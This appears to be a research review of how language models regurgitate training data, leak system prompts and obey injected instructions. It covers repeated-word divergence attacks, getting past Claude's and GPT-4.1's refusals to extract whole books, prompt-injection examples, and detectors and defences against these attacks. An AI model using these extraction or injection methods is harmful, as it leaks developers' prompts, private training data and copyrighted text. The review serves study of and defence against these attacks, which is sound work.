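Repetition was a poor way to extract memorised text from Llama 2 70B. Ko and colleagues found memorised passages in 8.6% of outputs when they prompted the model with random snippets of Wikipedia, compared with 0.2% for repetition. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern. The difference makes sense if repetition works by disrupting chat behaviour, because Llama 2 70B is a base model, which continues any text it receives and has no chat training to disrupt. A snippet at least gives it a topic on which it may have memorised something.

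It would also partly explain why ChatGPT was so unusual. The 2025 study tested 12 open models that had not been through chat training, and all of them diverged. Two Pythia models then produced memorised text in fewer than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B did so in fewer than 0.14%. After diverging, ChatGPT leaked far more than these base models, so it must differ in some other way too. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained it on the same text many times.

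### Repetition stops where copying should be easiest

Self-reinforcement should make a model increasingly likely to repeat a word it has already written hundreds of times. An induction head should have the same effect, because each earlier copy of the word is followed by another copy.

Nasr and colleagues measured the probability of another repeat in the one OpenAI model whose token probabilities were available. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, it fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. The model could evidently keep copying for a very long time, so it stopped because something goes wrong with long runs of one identical token, not because of length alone or a general bias against repetition.

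The researchers suggested that a long run of one repeated word acts like the token that separates documents in training data. Developers join many documents into one long training sequence, with this token between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before it. If a long run has a similar effect, the model will stop following its instructions and write as though it were starting a new document.

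They found some support for this in LLaMA 7B. As a run of one token grew longer, the queries in the last layer came to resemble the query at the special token that opens every input. But LLaMA 7B released no training text when it diverged, so the resemblance may explain why a model abandons its task but not why it releases training text.

### How an attention sink forms

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more specific cause in attention sinks, the positions that absorb a head's surplus attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other common models.

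Heads need some way to recognise the first token. Yona and colleagues traced how this works in Llama-2-7B, which contains two relevant stages.

The first attention layer marks the first token. Heads in this layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, because a token's query and key there point in nearly unrelated directions. But tokens can't attend to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. This makes its output from the layer so different from that of every later token that a single neuron can separate first tokens from the rest.

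Two neurons in the following layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to the first token's vector in the residual stream, which makes its norm (length) far greater than those of the other tokens' vectors. Heads in later layers then attend heavily to the first token. When the researchers set these two "sink neurons" to zero, the large norm disappeared.

The first stage detects whether a token has anything different from itself to attend to. In ordinary text, only the first token has nothing different to attend to, but in a long run of one word, this can also be true of later tokens.

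### Why a long run looks like a first token

The instruction to repeat the word stands before the run, so each copy does have a few different tokens to attend to. But their share of the attention shrinks as the run grows. Suppose that the instruction has 10 tokens and that a head in the first layer gives each of them 20 times as much weight as a copy of the repeated word (the numbers are made up):

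| Copies of the word | Attention on the instruction | Attention on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 20% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 83% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 95% |

Since all the copies carry the same content, attending to thousands of them gives almost the same result as attending to one. By the bottom row, this layer's output for the last copy is nearly the same as if the word appeared alone.

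Yona and colleagues prove that this must happen eventually. Their theorem concerns a fixed opening followed by $n$ copies of one token. As $n$ grows without limit, the model's internal representation of the last copy converges to the representation that the token would have as the entire input. For the attention step of a one-layer model, the gap is at most

$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n},$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens in the opening, $r$ is the length of the largest vector that a head can copy, and $e^{\delta}$ limits how strongly attention can favour one token over another. Doubling the run halves this bound. The proof then extends the convergence to any number of layers. It covers the usual methods of telling a model where each token stands, because those methods affect only where heads attend and not what they copy.

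The theorem doesn't give a useful estimate of how many copies a real model needs, so the researchers measured it. They counted how many repeats it took for the repeated token to become a sink:

| Model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons found |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

In all four models, the neurons that enlarged the first token also enlarged the repeated tokens, and switching them off shrank both. This is good causal evidence that the two effects share a mechanism. The evidence about the earlier stage is narrower, since Yona and colleagues say the first attention layer behaved this way only in Llama-2.

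The account also suggests why repeating a word of several tokens is less likely to release training text. If a word consists of the tokens A and B, each A in the run can attend to many Bs, and each B to many As, so neither resembles a token standing alone. The account is harder to reconcile with the phrases that affected ChatGPT in the Dropbox tests. They may be exceptions, because the first layer of Llama-2 handles some groups of different tokens alike.

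Some words, however, did not become sinks in Llama-2 even after 1,200 repeats. The theorem applies to every token, so these words may become sinks after more repeats than the researchers tried. Nasr and colleagues likewise found that repeating the most effective words extracted over 100 times as much memorised text from ChatGPT as repeating the least effective ones.

### Repairing the sink neurons

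If sinks on repeated words cause divergence, preventing them should let the model keep repeating. Yona and colleagues wrote a small patch that does this. It records a sink neuron's activity at the second token of the prompt, where there is normally no sink, and imposes that value on all later positions. The first token keeps its own value, so the model still has the one sink it needs.

With the patch, models that had diverged kept to the repeated word. The researchers demonstrate this with examples and don't report how often the patch works. They did measure its side effects on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points:

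| Test | LLaMA-1-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems right for the two LLaMA models, apart from one drop of almost two points. Mistral got slightly worse on every test, which is less likely to be chance. The tests contain few long runs of identical tokens, so they don't measure how the patch affects files that contain many, like tables padded with blanks.

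The patch doesn't change any attention heads. If it restores repetition, the heads that copy the word must already have been able to do so, and the false sinks were interfering. Nobody has checked whether those heads are induction heads. The researchers could test this by removing the induction heads from a patched model and seeing whether it still repeats the word.

### The missing step from sinks to training text

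Yona and colleagues explain why a model stops repeating, but they say they don't know how attention sinks lead to leaked training text and leave that question to future work.

Yona and colleagues' one example from a model with public training data is weak evidence. After 50 repeats of a short word, Pythia-12B wrote a few sentences about preparing a digital model for 3D printing. A web page in its training data makes the same points in different words, so the output is at most a paraphrase and wouldn't count as memorised under the 50-token rule. Any model trained on text about 3D printing could have written it. Fifty repeats are also far fewer than the 450 or more that produced sinks in the other models, and the paper doesn't report sink neurons for Pythia, so Pythia may have diverged for another reason.

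The theorem suggests a possible explanation for the missing step. If the last copy of a repeated word looks to the model like that word on its own, the model should continue as if it had been given only that word, with no instructions or conversation. It would then write text like the opening of a web page, and some openings would lead it into a page it has memorised. On this account, sinks and repetition only remove the context that was keeping the model on another task, and have no special connection with memorisation.

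Ko and colleagues prompted base models with repeated words and, for comparison, with the marker that ends a document. Llama 2 70B produced memorised text in four of 500 outputs (0.8%) after the marker and in one of 500 (0.2%) after repeated words. These counts are too small to tell whether the two kinds of prompt differ.

Their main finding is that a model is very uncertain just before it produces memorised text. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

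$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log_2 p_t(v),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. An entropy of 6.64 bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 100 tokens. This was the average over the five tokens before a memorised passage when the researchers prompted models with random tokens. In runs without memorised text, the first five tokens averaged 6.10 bits, equivalent to about 69 choices. With a model whose chat behaviour they had weakened by further training, the gap was much larger, at 7.21 against 3.81 bits.

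Ko and colleagues think that this uncertainty may be necessary for such leaks, though not sufficient. The evidence for repeated words is slight, because Llama 2 70B leaked a passage in only one of its 500 runs. The comparison is also uneven, since it is between the tokens just before a passage and those at the start of a run. Some uncertainty is bound to occur whenever a model switches from one text to another, so the spike may reflect the switch more than the approach of memorized text.

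Even so, this is the reverse of a repetition loop, where the probability of the next token climbs towards 1. Once the model has started the memorised passage, it presumably gives the next token a high probability again, as it did in the passages that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro examined.

### Extracting whole books

Repetition is no longer the most productive way to study memorisation in commercial models. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

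The researchers started by giving a model the first few words of a book and asking it to continue. If the reply contained an unbroken match covering at least 60% of the book's next words, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the model announced the end of the book, or their budget ran out. Gemini and Grok complied with the initial request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers used a known technique to get past the refusals.

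A strict word-for-word comparison would miss passages with small mistakes, but counting every shared phrase would credit the model with expressions that occur in any novel. Ahmed and colleagues therefore count only long stretches that match almost exactly:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall}=\frac{\text{words of the book in long, nearly exact matches}}{\text{words in the book}}.$$

If such matches cover 30,000 words of a 100,000-word novel, the score is 30%. These were the scores for one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

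| Model | Complied at first | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | Yes | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% of the text or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of which are in the public domain. Most of the books were already known to be heavily memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, so the attacks would probably recover less of a typical book. The settings differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank them.

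The researchers informed the four companies in September 2025. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### What extraction can reveal about mechanism

Ahmed and colleagues could see only the models' output, not their internal states. But the prompt contained just a sentence or two of the book, and the model returned nearly all the rest, so most of the text must have come from the weights rather than the context. Copying can't supply a sentence that hasn't yet appeared, though it may have helped with details such as recurring names, which the model could copy from its earlier output.

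A low score is much harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter because it refused to go on, which reflects its refusal training and is little evidence of what it remembers. The chat model, one of the two OpenAI models from 2023, completed almost none of the passages it had produced under the other prompt, so a test using completions alone would have greatly underestimated what it had memorised.

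A model's output can also rule out some explanations of divergence. One-token and multi-token words have different effects when repeated, which counts against any theory that a model diverges simply because the repetition has gone on too long. But output alone can't show whether a model stops repeating the word because of false sinks, because its instructions have too little influence, or both. Yona and colleagues had to change individual neurons to connect the sinks to the repeated word.

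The obvious next experiment is to apply the patch to a model with public training data and count the leaks with and without it. This would be slow, because a Pythia model that leaks in fewer than 0.05% of attempts would yield fewer than five leaks in 10,000. A faster test would use passages that the model is known to have memorised. Researchers could give the model the opening of a passage, both alone and after a long run of one word, and compare the probability of the rest. If the run makes no difference, it only clears away the earlier context. If the run makes the rest of the passage more probable, and the patch removes that advantage, then the sinks must help the model recall it.

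## Whether injected and hidden instructions are copied or obeyed

Copying heads could explain how a model reproduces a system prompt or an injected command word for word, because that text is already in the context. A model that recites a novel, by contrast, has to recall most of it from its weights. Copying heads are a much less likely explanation for why a model obeys an injected command.

### Reciting, repeating and obeying

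Suppose a developer gives a recipe assistant the system prompt "Suggest only vegetarian dishes." A user asks it to summarise a web page about soup, and the page contains the sentence "Write your answer in French." Three different things could go wrong:

| Behaviour | What the assistant does | Could copying heads explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting the system prompt | Includes "Suggest only vegetarian dishes" in its answer | Yes, once the model has begun the sentence |
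| Repeating injected text | Includes "Write your answer in French" in an English summary | Yes, once the model has begun the sentence |
| Obeying injected text | Summarises the page in French | Hardly, since the French words aren't in the context |

If a page contains the command "Write the word *turnip*" and the model writes "turnip", it has both followed the command and copied a word from it. Tests that use commands like this can't show which mechanism was responsible.

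Researchers differ on how prompt injection relates to system-prompt extraction. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) treats disclosure of a system prompt as one possible outcome of prompt injection. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) distinguish injection, which is meant to override the developer's instructions, from extraction, which is meant to reveal them. Success at one doesn't establish success at the other. They also count a paraphrase as a leak. Token induction heads would not produce a paraphrase, though the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found might.

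In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues report a test that supports the separation. A detector designed for prompt injection caught only 38% of the queries they used to extract system prompts. They also tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, and 1,064 disclosed their system prompts. About 52% of those 1,064 had instructions not to disclose them.

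### Attention while a model recites its prompt

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, looked for attention heads that connect a recited prompt to the original. Let $p_t$ be the $t$-th token of the system prompt, $g_t$ its copy in the output, and $a(g_t,p_t)$ a head's attention weight between them. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, one of their indicators is

$$\alpha_{\text{cur}}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{N}a(g_t,p_t)\right)^{1/N}.$$

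Another indicator, $\alpha_{\text{pre}}$, connects $g_t$ to the preceding prompt token, $p_{t-1}$. The prefix-matching score instead looks at the token that comes next. Suppose the model is reciting "Suggest only vegetarian dishes" and has just written "only":

| Measure | Prompt token connected to "only" |
|---|---|
| $\alpha_{\text{pre}}$ | Suggest |
| $\alpha_{\text{cur}}$ | only |
| Prefix-matching score | vegetarian |

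The notation is ambiguous. On a literal reading, neither indicator identifies induction heads, and a high $\alpha_{\text{cur}}$ would identify heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. But if $a(g_t,p_t)$ is the weight the head used while the model was choosing $g_t$, the current token was still $g_{t-1}$, and $\alpha_{\text{cur}}$ measures prefix matching.

The indicators also use different averages. The prefix-matching score is an ordinary mean, while $\alpha_{\text{cur}}$ is a geometric mean, so a head needs a strong connection at every token to score well on $\alpha_{\text{cur}}$. One weak connection can pull a geometric mean close to zero. Weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.001 have an ordinary mean of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.09.

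Liang and colleagues compared three successful extractions with three failures. In the successful extractions, 8 to 10 heads had unusually high $\alpha_{\text{cur}}$ scores, and these heads were largely the same across prompts. The researchers suggest that models acquire these heads in pretraining and that certain requests activate them.

Six cases are very few, and the design almost guarantees a difference. Heads that match repeated text will be active whatever caused the repetition, as in a repetition loop, and the failures contained no repeated text to match. A fairer comparison would use cases where the model repeats an ordinary sentence because the user asked it to.

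Other results from the same study are better evidence that models copy the text. Some of the system prompts were descriptions of software functions, full of web addresses and generated keys. When prompts were long, models reproduced these descriptions verbatim more often than they did prompts in ordinary language. A model could hardly guess a generated key, so it must have copied it from the context.

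Liang and colleagues also tried to disrupt the copying by adding a decoy prompt, which cut the share of prompts that Llama-2 disclosed word for word from 37% to 9%. The attention that had linked the output to the real prompt now linked it to the decoy. Copying heads would behave this way, but the pattern would look the same if something else had led the model to choose the decoy. Decoys did less well in Yang and colleagues' tests, which included newer attacks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most disclosure, models with decoys scored 5.3 to 6.2, while those with the strongest defences scored 1.1 to 2.0.

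Familiar wording may also make models more likely to disclose a prompt. Liang and colleagues found that models disclosed prompts more often when the wording was easy for them to predict. But when the researchers had prompts rewritten to be harder to predict, exact disclosure rose from 37% to 59%. They suggest that the rewritten prompts were still familiar to the models because a language model had written them.

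### How a recitation begins

An induction head can continue a sentence from the system prompt, but something else has to start it. Yang and colleagues studied what happens at that point when the system prompt contains an instruction not to disclose it. They compared the average attention on the tokens of that instruction, $A_{\text{def}}$, with the average attention on the user's query, $A_{\text{query}}$:

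$$\text{defence attention ratio}=\frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}}+A_{\text{query}}}.$$

They ran 200,000 combinations of prompts, queries and defensive instructions on each of three open models. When the model went on to disclose its prompt, the ratio tended to be lower, even at the first token of the answer. The researchers call this attention drift. They traced it to a small difference in how closely the two passages match the attention head's query vector, which the softmax function magnifies. For example, a lead of 2 in the score before softmax gives a passage about seven times as much attention.

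Low attention to the defensive instruction may cause disclosure, but it could also be a by-product of processing in other components that has already determined the response. Yang and colleagues trained a set of vectors, placed after the instruction, to draw attention back to it. The vectors protected prompts about as well as the strongest existing defences and did less harm to ordinary answers. However, the training also directly rewarded refusals, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

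Models sometimes recite their instructions without being asked. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), researchers placed a protective system prompt after 200 examples of unwanted behaviour. Gemma-3-27B tended to repeat the system prompt before answering, which the researchers interpreted as the model reinforcing its goal. A model can therefore recite the developer's instructions while also obeying them.

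### Attention shifts when a prompt contains an injection

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) studied obedience to injected commands. For each head, they summed the attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer, to the developer's original instruction. In certain heads, this sum fell sharply when the data contained an injected command, because attention moved to the command. They call this the distraction effect. More successful kinds of attack produced a larger fall across the whole model.

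To find the heads most affected, they used 30 random sentences and an instruction to say a particular word. They then made a second version of each sentence with an added command to say something else. A head counts as important if

$$(\mu_N-k\sigma_N)-(\mu_A+k\sigma_A)>0,$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_h$ on normal inputs, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the same for inputs with an injection. The default is $k=4$. Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the instruction normally and 0.20 during an attack, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The two terms are 0.48 and 0.36, so the head qualifies. In Llama-3-8B, only 0.3% of heads do, or about three of 1,024.

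The detector averages attention on the instruction over the set $H$ of important heads:

$$\text{focus score}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}S_h.$$

It flags an input as an attack when the score is below a threshold. The table compares it with two text classifiers trained to detect injections. Each number is an AUROC score, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal input, so guessing would score 0.5.

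| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, on five models | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Prompt-Guard | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI detector | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Choosing the right heads matters. On the deepset data, using every head in Llama-3-8B lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.82.

The important heads could include copying heads. The task used to select them asks for a particular word with and without an injection, so it may favour heads that fetch that word. But a standard induction head would fetch it only if it followed an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last token, which isn't necessarily the case. Hung and colleagues don't report prefix-matching scores. The same heads also shift their attention in tasks such as correcting grammar, so they probably do more than fetch a requested word.

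Accurately detecting injected instructions from a shift in attention doesn't show that the shift makes the model obey them. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a case where strong attention had no effect. The researchers edited a model's internal state to make it write about a different topic from the one requested. The model then attended to the requested topic two to three times as much as usual, but removing that attention never brought it back to that topic. In unedited runs, removing the same attention made the model lose the topic.

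### When attention doesn't leave the instruction

In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee made two criticisms of Attention Tracker in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. It needs inputs labelled as normal or attacked to choose its heads, although Hung and colleagues describe it as training-free. It also assumes that useful heads always attend *less* to the original instruction during an attack.

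They tested the method on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use tools to carry out tasks such as handling bank records and workplace messages. Their alternative, AttnDA, uses every head. It first calculates the share $f_h$ of each head's attention that goes to the instruction, out of its attention to the instruction and data together. Apart from a small stabilising term, the head's weight is

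$$w_h=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_N}{v_A+v_N},$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of $f_h$. A head whose attention to the instruction rises during an attack gets a positive weight, and one whose attention falls gets a negative weight. The sum of $w_hf_h$ over all heads is the suspicion score. These are the average AUROC scores on AgentDojo for five models:

| Labelled examples used | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
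|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Other AgentDojo tasks | 0.62 | 0.94 |

With synthetic examples, Attention Tracker was barely better than guessing, though it scored 0.97 on the deepset data in the same study. AttnDA needed examples from AgentDojo itself to do well. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads gave the instruction a larger share of attention when an injection was present, and Attention Tracker's rule discards all of them.

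The weights that AttnDA learned from AgentDojo had little in common with those it learned from other datasets, which is evidence against the same few heads responding to every injection. However, the AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, and the weights of about a quarter of the heads didn't reliably keep the same sign across resamples of the training data.

### Detecting an injection and predicting its success

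An input can contain an injected command that the model ignores. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one classifier to detect injections and another to predict whether they will succeed. Both classifiers use the instruction's share of attention in every head, measured before the model starts to answer. The system rejects an input only if it detects an injection and predicts that the model will follow it.

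The first classifier and Attention Tracker both detected injections with a perfect score of 1.000 on all six models tested. But the first classifier predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the two-classifier system.

The difference affects how often a defence rejects inputs that the model would have handled correctly. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to judge the sentiment of a text under a basic instruction, and 322 of 500 injections failed without any defence. Attention Tracker rejected all 322 of those inputs, while BASIS rejected 12% of them. Of the 500 attacks, 1.6% got past BASIS and succeeded. In the worst case, 24% of attacks designed to fool the second classifier did so.

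For Qwen3-8B, the first classifier used about 10 heads and the second typically used 100 to 300. Qin and colleagues conclude that a model registers an injection in a few heads, whereas following it depends on many. The counts partly reflect their settings, because they penalised extra heads much more heavily in the first classifier. But that classifier stayed perfect with very few heads, while the second gradually got worse as heads were dropped, which suggests a real difference.

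Models were most vulnerable to injected instructions in translation tasks. They can't simply ignore an injected instruction there, because a correct translation requires them to translate it without following it.

### The same words as an instruction or as data

Copying depends on which tokens are in the context, but obeying an instruction also depends on the role those tokens play. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prompts containing the sentence "Calculate 24 plus 76." In one, the user asks the model to execute the sentence, and in the other, to summarise it as a note. An induction head could find the same matches in both prompts, so those matches alone can't determine which task the model should do.

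Yu and colleagues could tell from a model's internal state whether text was serving as an instruction or as data, even when quotation marks and other formatting gave no clue. In Qwen2.5-7B, they then used the average difference between the instruction and data states to define a "role direction". Replacing the state's component along this direction in layers 18 to 22 with the one from another request changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases, while replacing the rest of the state changed it in 4% to 7%. Replacing the role component between layers 8 and 16 never changed the choice, even though the role was already readable there.

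This experiment doesn't isolate role, because both requests were instructions that called for different tools. The direction must also carry some information about tool choice. A test with injected commands provides more direct evidence. Weakening the signal in this direction cut the commands' success rate from 46% to 26% without reducing accuracy on normal tasks.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, also found a gap between detecting an attack and acting on it. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, they could detect attacks from the first layer. They then averaged the model's internal state over runs in which it resisted an attack, and inserted that average into runs in which it complied. This had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases.

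Patching only that layer's attention output worked in 21% of cases, as did patching only its MLP output. Most of the signal therefore comes from earlier layers, and induction heads could help produce it. The finding may not extend to commands hidden in documents. In a first test on those, the inserted state worked no better than a random vector.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposes that models obey injected instructions because they mistake them for the user's, an explanation that doesn't involve copying. Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, such as a web search. The researchers trained classifiers on identical passages in different tags to measure which role the model assigns to text. By this measure, the model treated text written like a user's message as the user's, even when it was tagged as something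 else. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model send out private data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when this confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. This is a correlation, and the attacks may have succeeded partly because commands that sound more like a user's are also clearer.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have removed a model's induction heads and measured whether it still recites its system prompt or follows injected commands. The proposed link between these heads and echoing is based on similarities between attention patterns. Liang and colleagues suggest disabling the 8 to 10 heads they found, but didn't try it.

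Two studies come close to testing whether models copy or obey injected instructions. In *IterInject* (2026), successful and failed injections differed in how much attention the injected text received in layers 31 to 47, and particular heads accounted for the difference, but this is only a correlation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Broad measures of where attention went didn't explain when models complied, but removing certain heads made them comply less often. The researchers chose those heads by how much each head's output changed, not by prefix matching.

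A direct test could use the recipe assistant. The system prompt would include a random code, so that the model could neither recall nor guess it, and the injected command would ask for an answer in French. If induction heads supply the wording of echoed text but don't cause obedience, removing them should have these effects:

| Measurement | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Whether the model starts to recite its system prompt | Little change |
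| Probability of each later token, given the correct words so far | Large fall |
| Whether it repeats an injected sentence word for word | Large fall, perhaps with paraphrases instead |
| Whether it answers in French because the web page says so | Little change |

The ablation could follow Crosbie and Shutova, who removed the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compared this with removing random heads. They also tried blocking only the attention pattern that makes a head an induction head, which would do less damage to the head's other functions. The random heads should exclude strong induction heads, as in Bajaj and colleagues' experiments.

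Researchers would also need to check that the model still answers in French when its user asks it to. If it doesn't, the model may be obeying the web page less only because it has become worse at following any instruction. As another control, they could ask the model to quote a sentence it is allowed to share. If removing the heads makes the model worse at this as much as it makes it worse at reciting the system prompt, the heads copy text in general and have no special role in leaks.

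A test that counts only exact copies could exaggerate the effect of ablation, as it could with memorised passages. If ablation lowered the average probability of each token from 0.99 to 0.95, the chance of reciting a 50-token prompt perfectly would fall from about 61% to 8%, but the model would still disclose most of the prompt.

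## Whether copying can be weakened without losing useful abilities

Weakening copying to prevent a failure may also make a model worse at useful work, such as quoting a document or continuing a pattern set by examples in its prompt. Published results suggest that the methods that weaken copying most also do the most harm to tasks that depend on it, while the milder ones mostly act on something other than induction heads. Researchers have usually tested each method on only one failure, so it's unclear whether a remedy for loops would help with regurgitation or echoing.

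### Switching off neurons and heads

Doan and colleagues reduced looping in Llama-3.1-8B by switching off its top 3% of induction heads. They got a similar result by switching off the repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers, which cut repetition by up to 40%.

To measure any loss of useful abilities, they gave the model prompts with ten short sequences, each marked "Foo" if it followed a certain pattern and "Bar" if it didn't. The model then had to classify a new sequence. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. Each neuron column is for 250 repetition neurons.

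| Pattern | Matching sequences, heads off | Matching sequences, late neurons off | Matching sequences, middle neurons off | Other sequences, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair (XHXH) | −77 | −43 | −4 | +15 |
| Repeated letter (VDDD) | −77 | −56 | −2 | +19 |
| Mirror image (XBVBX) | −75 | −68 | −7 | +38 |
| Fruit, then animal | −53 | −38 | −2 | +3 |
| Vegetable, then vehicle | −63 | −59 | −5 | +18 |

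Without its induction heads, the model mostly fails to recognise the patterns. The gains in the last column are not much of an improvement, since a model that always answered "Bar" would get all of those sequences right. Doan and colleagues also think that removing the heads makes the model less likely to identify a pattern.

When they removed more heads, the gains on the three letter patterns shrank, and the model's output had broken down. They argue that heads are too coarse a target for fine control. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads but 458,752 neurons, so 31 heads are 3% of the total while 250 neurons are about 0.05%. The method also sets all of a head's attention weights to zero, which deletes everything the head contributes. Mean ablation might do less damage. Qwen2.5-7B declined more smoothly under the same method, so the fragility depends partly on the model.

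Switching off repetition neurons in the middle fifth of the layers was the best compromise. It reduced looping, did little harm to pattern recognition and hardly affected translation into English. The researchers scored translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Without examples in the prompt, the score changed by −0.8 for Czech, +0.2 for German and less than +0.1 for Chinese. Switching off repetition neurons in the late layers instead lowered the scores by 12.0, 6.7 and 5.8, respectively.

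The translation test shows that the treatment is fairly safe, but not that it reduces repetition in translations. Less repetition should have raised the share of distinct word pairs in the output, but that share fell very slightly. Switching off late neurons does not harm translation in every model, since it improved all three translation scores in Qwen2.5-7B.

Both treatments start only after a loop has begun, which limits the damage to useful abilities. The withdrawn proposal would instead scale down induction heads as an answer gets longer, whether or not a loop has begun.

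### Bypassing attention in whole layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tried to reduce regurgitation by disabling attention one layer at a time. They replaced the attention weights of every head in a layer with an identity matrix, so that each position attends only to itself. Given *mip tov rul zeb mip*, an induction head in that layer would read *mip* at position 5 instead of *tov* at position 2. The MLP layers are unchanged. Setting the attention output to zero is simpler but disturbs the residual stream so much that the model writes gibberish.

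They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. For each family they collected 15,000 training passages, over 90% of which were extractable from every model in it. These were the results of bypassing attention in different places:

| Attention bypassed | Recall of memorised passages | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| One early layer | Almost none | Benchmark scores near chance, incoherent text |
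| One layer in the last quarter | Much lower | Little change |
| Every layer in one quarter | Almost no exact matches | Smallest loss when it is the last quarter |

Scores fell least on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physical problems. They fell more on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best ending for a short description, and LAMBADA, where it supplies the last word of a long passage. However, some altered versions of one GPT-Neo model beat the original on LAMBADA.

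Benchmarks like these can miss serious damage. Bypassing the first layer sometimes left scores high even though the model could no longer write a coherent sentence. The case for bypassing late layers is stronger, because doing so barely raised perplexity on Wikipedia text and the sample outputs still made sense.

Menta and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If $v$ is a layer's normal output at the last position and $v'$ is its output with attention bypassed, then

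$$\lVert v'-v\rVert\le(1+\lVert W\rVert)\,M\,(1-\alpha)+\epsilon.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention that the last position gives itself, and $M$ is the greatest distance between the last position's vector and any other position's. $W$ is a linear approximation of the MLP layer, and $\epsilon$ covers the error in that approximation. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, bypassing attention changes little, because the last position gave little attention to other positions. A second theorem shows that a change made in an early layer can grow as later layers process it, which is consistent with the collapse when attention is bypassed in early layers. But both theorems give only upper limits and apply equally to memorised and ordinary text, so they don't explain why recall suffers more than other abilities.

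Bypassing a single layer also reduced recall less in larger models. Menta and colleagues used only greedy decoding and the original openings of the passages. Other prompts might still retrieve the text, as they often did when Huang and colleagues tested unlearning methods.

Bypassing a layer disables all of its heads, including any induction heads, so the results show that late attention layers matter for recall but don't show that copying heads do.

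### Learned gates against prompt injection

A defence against prompt injection needs to be more selective. A model that summarises a web page has to copy names and figures from it but ignore any commands it contains. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to do this by letting each attention head learn how much to read from untrusted text.

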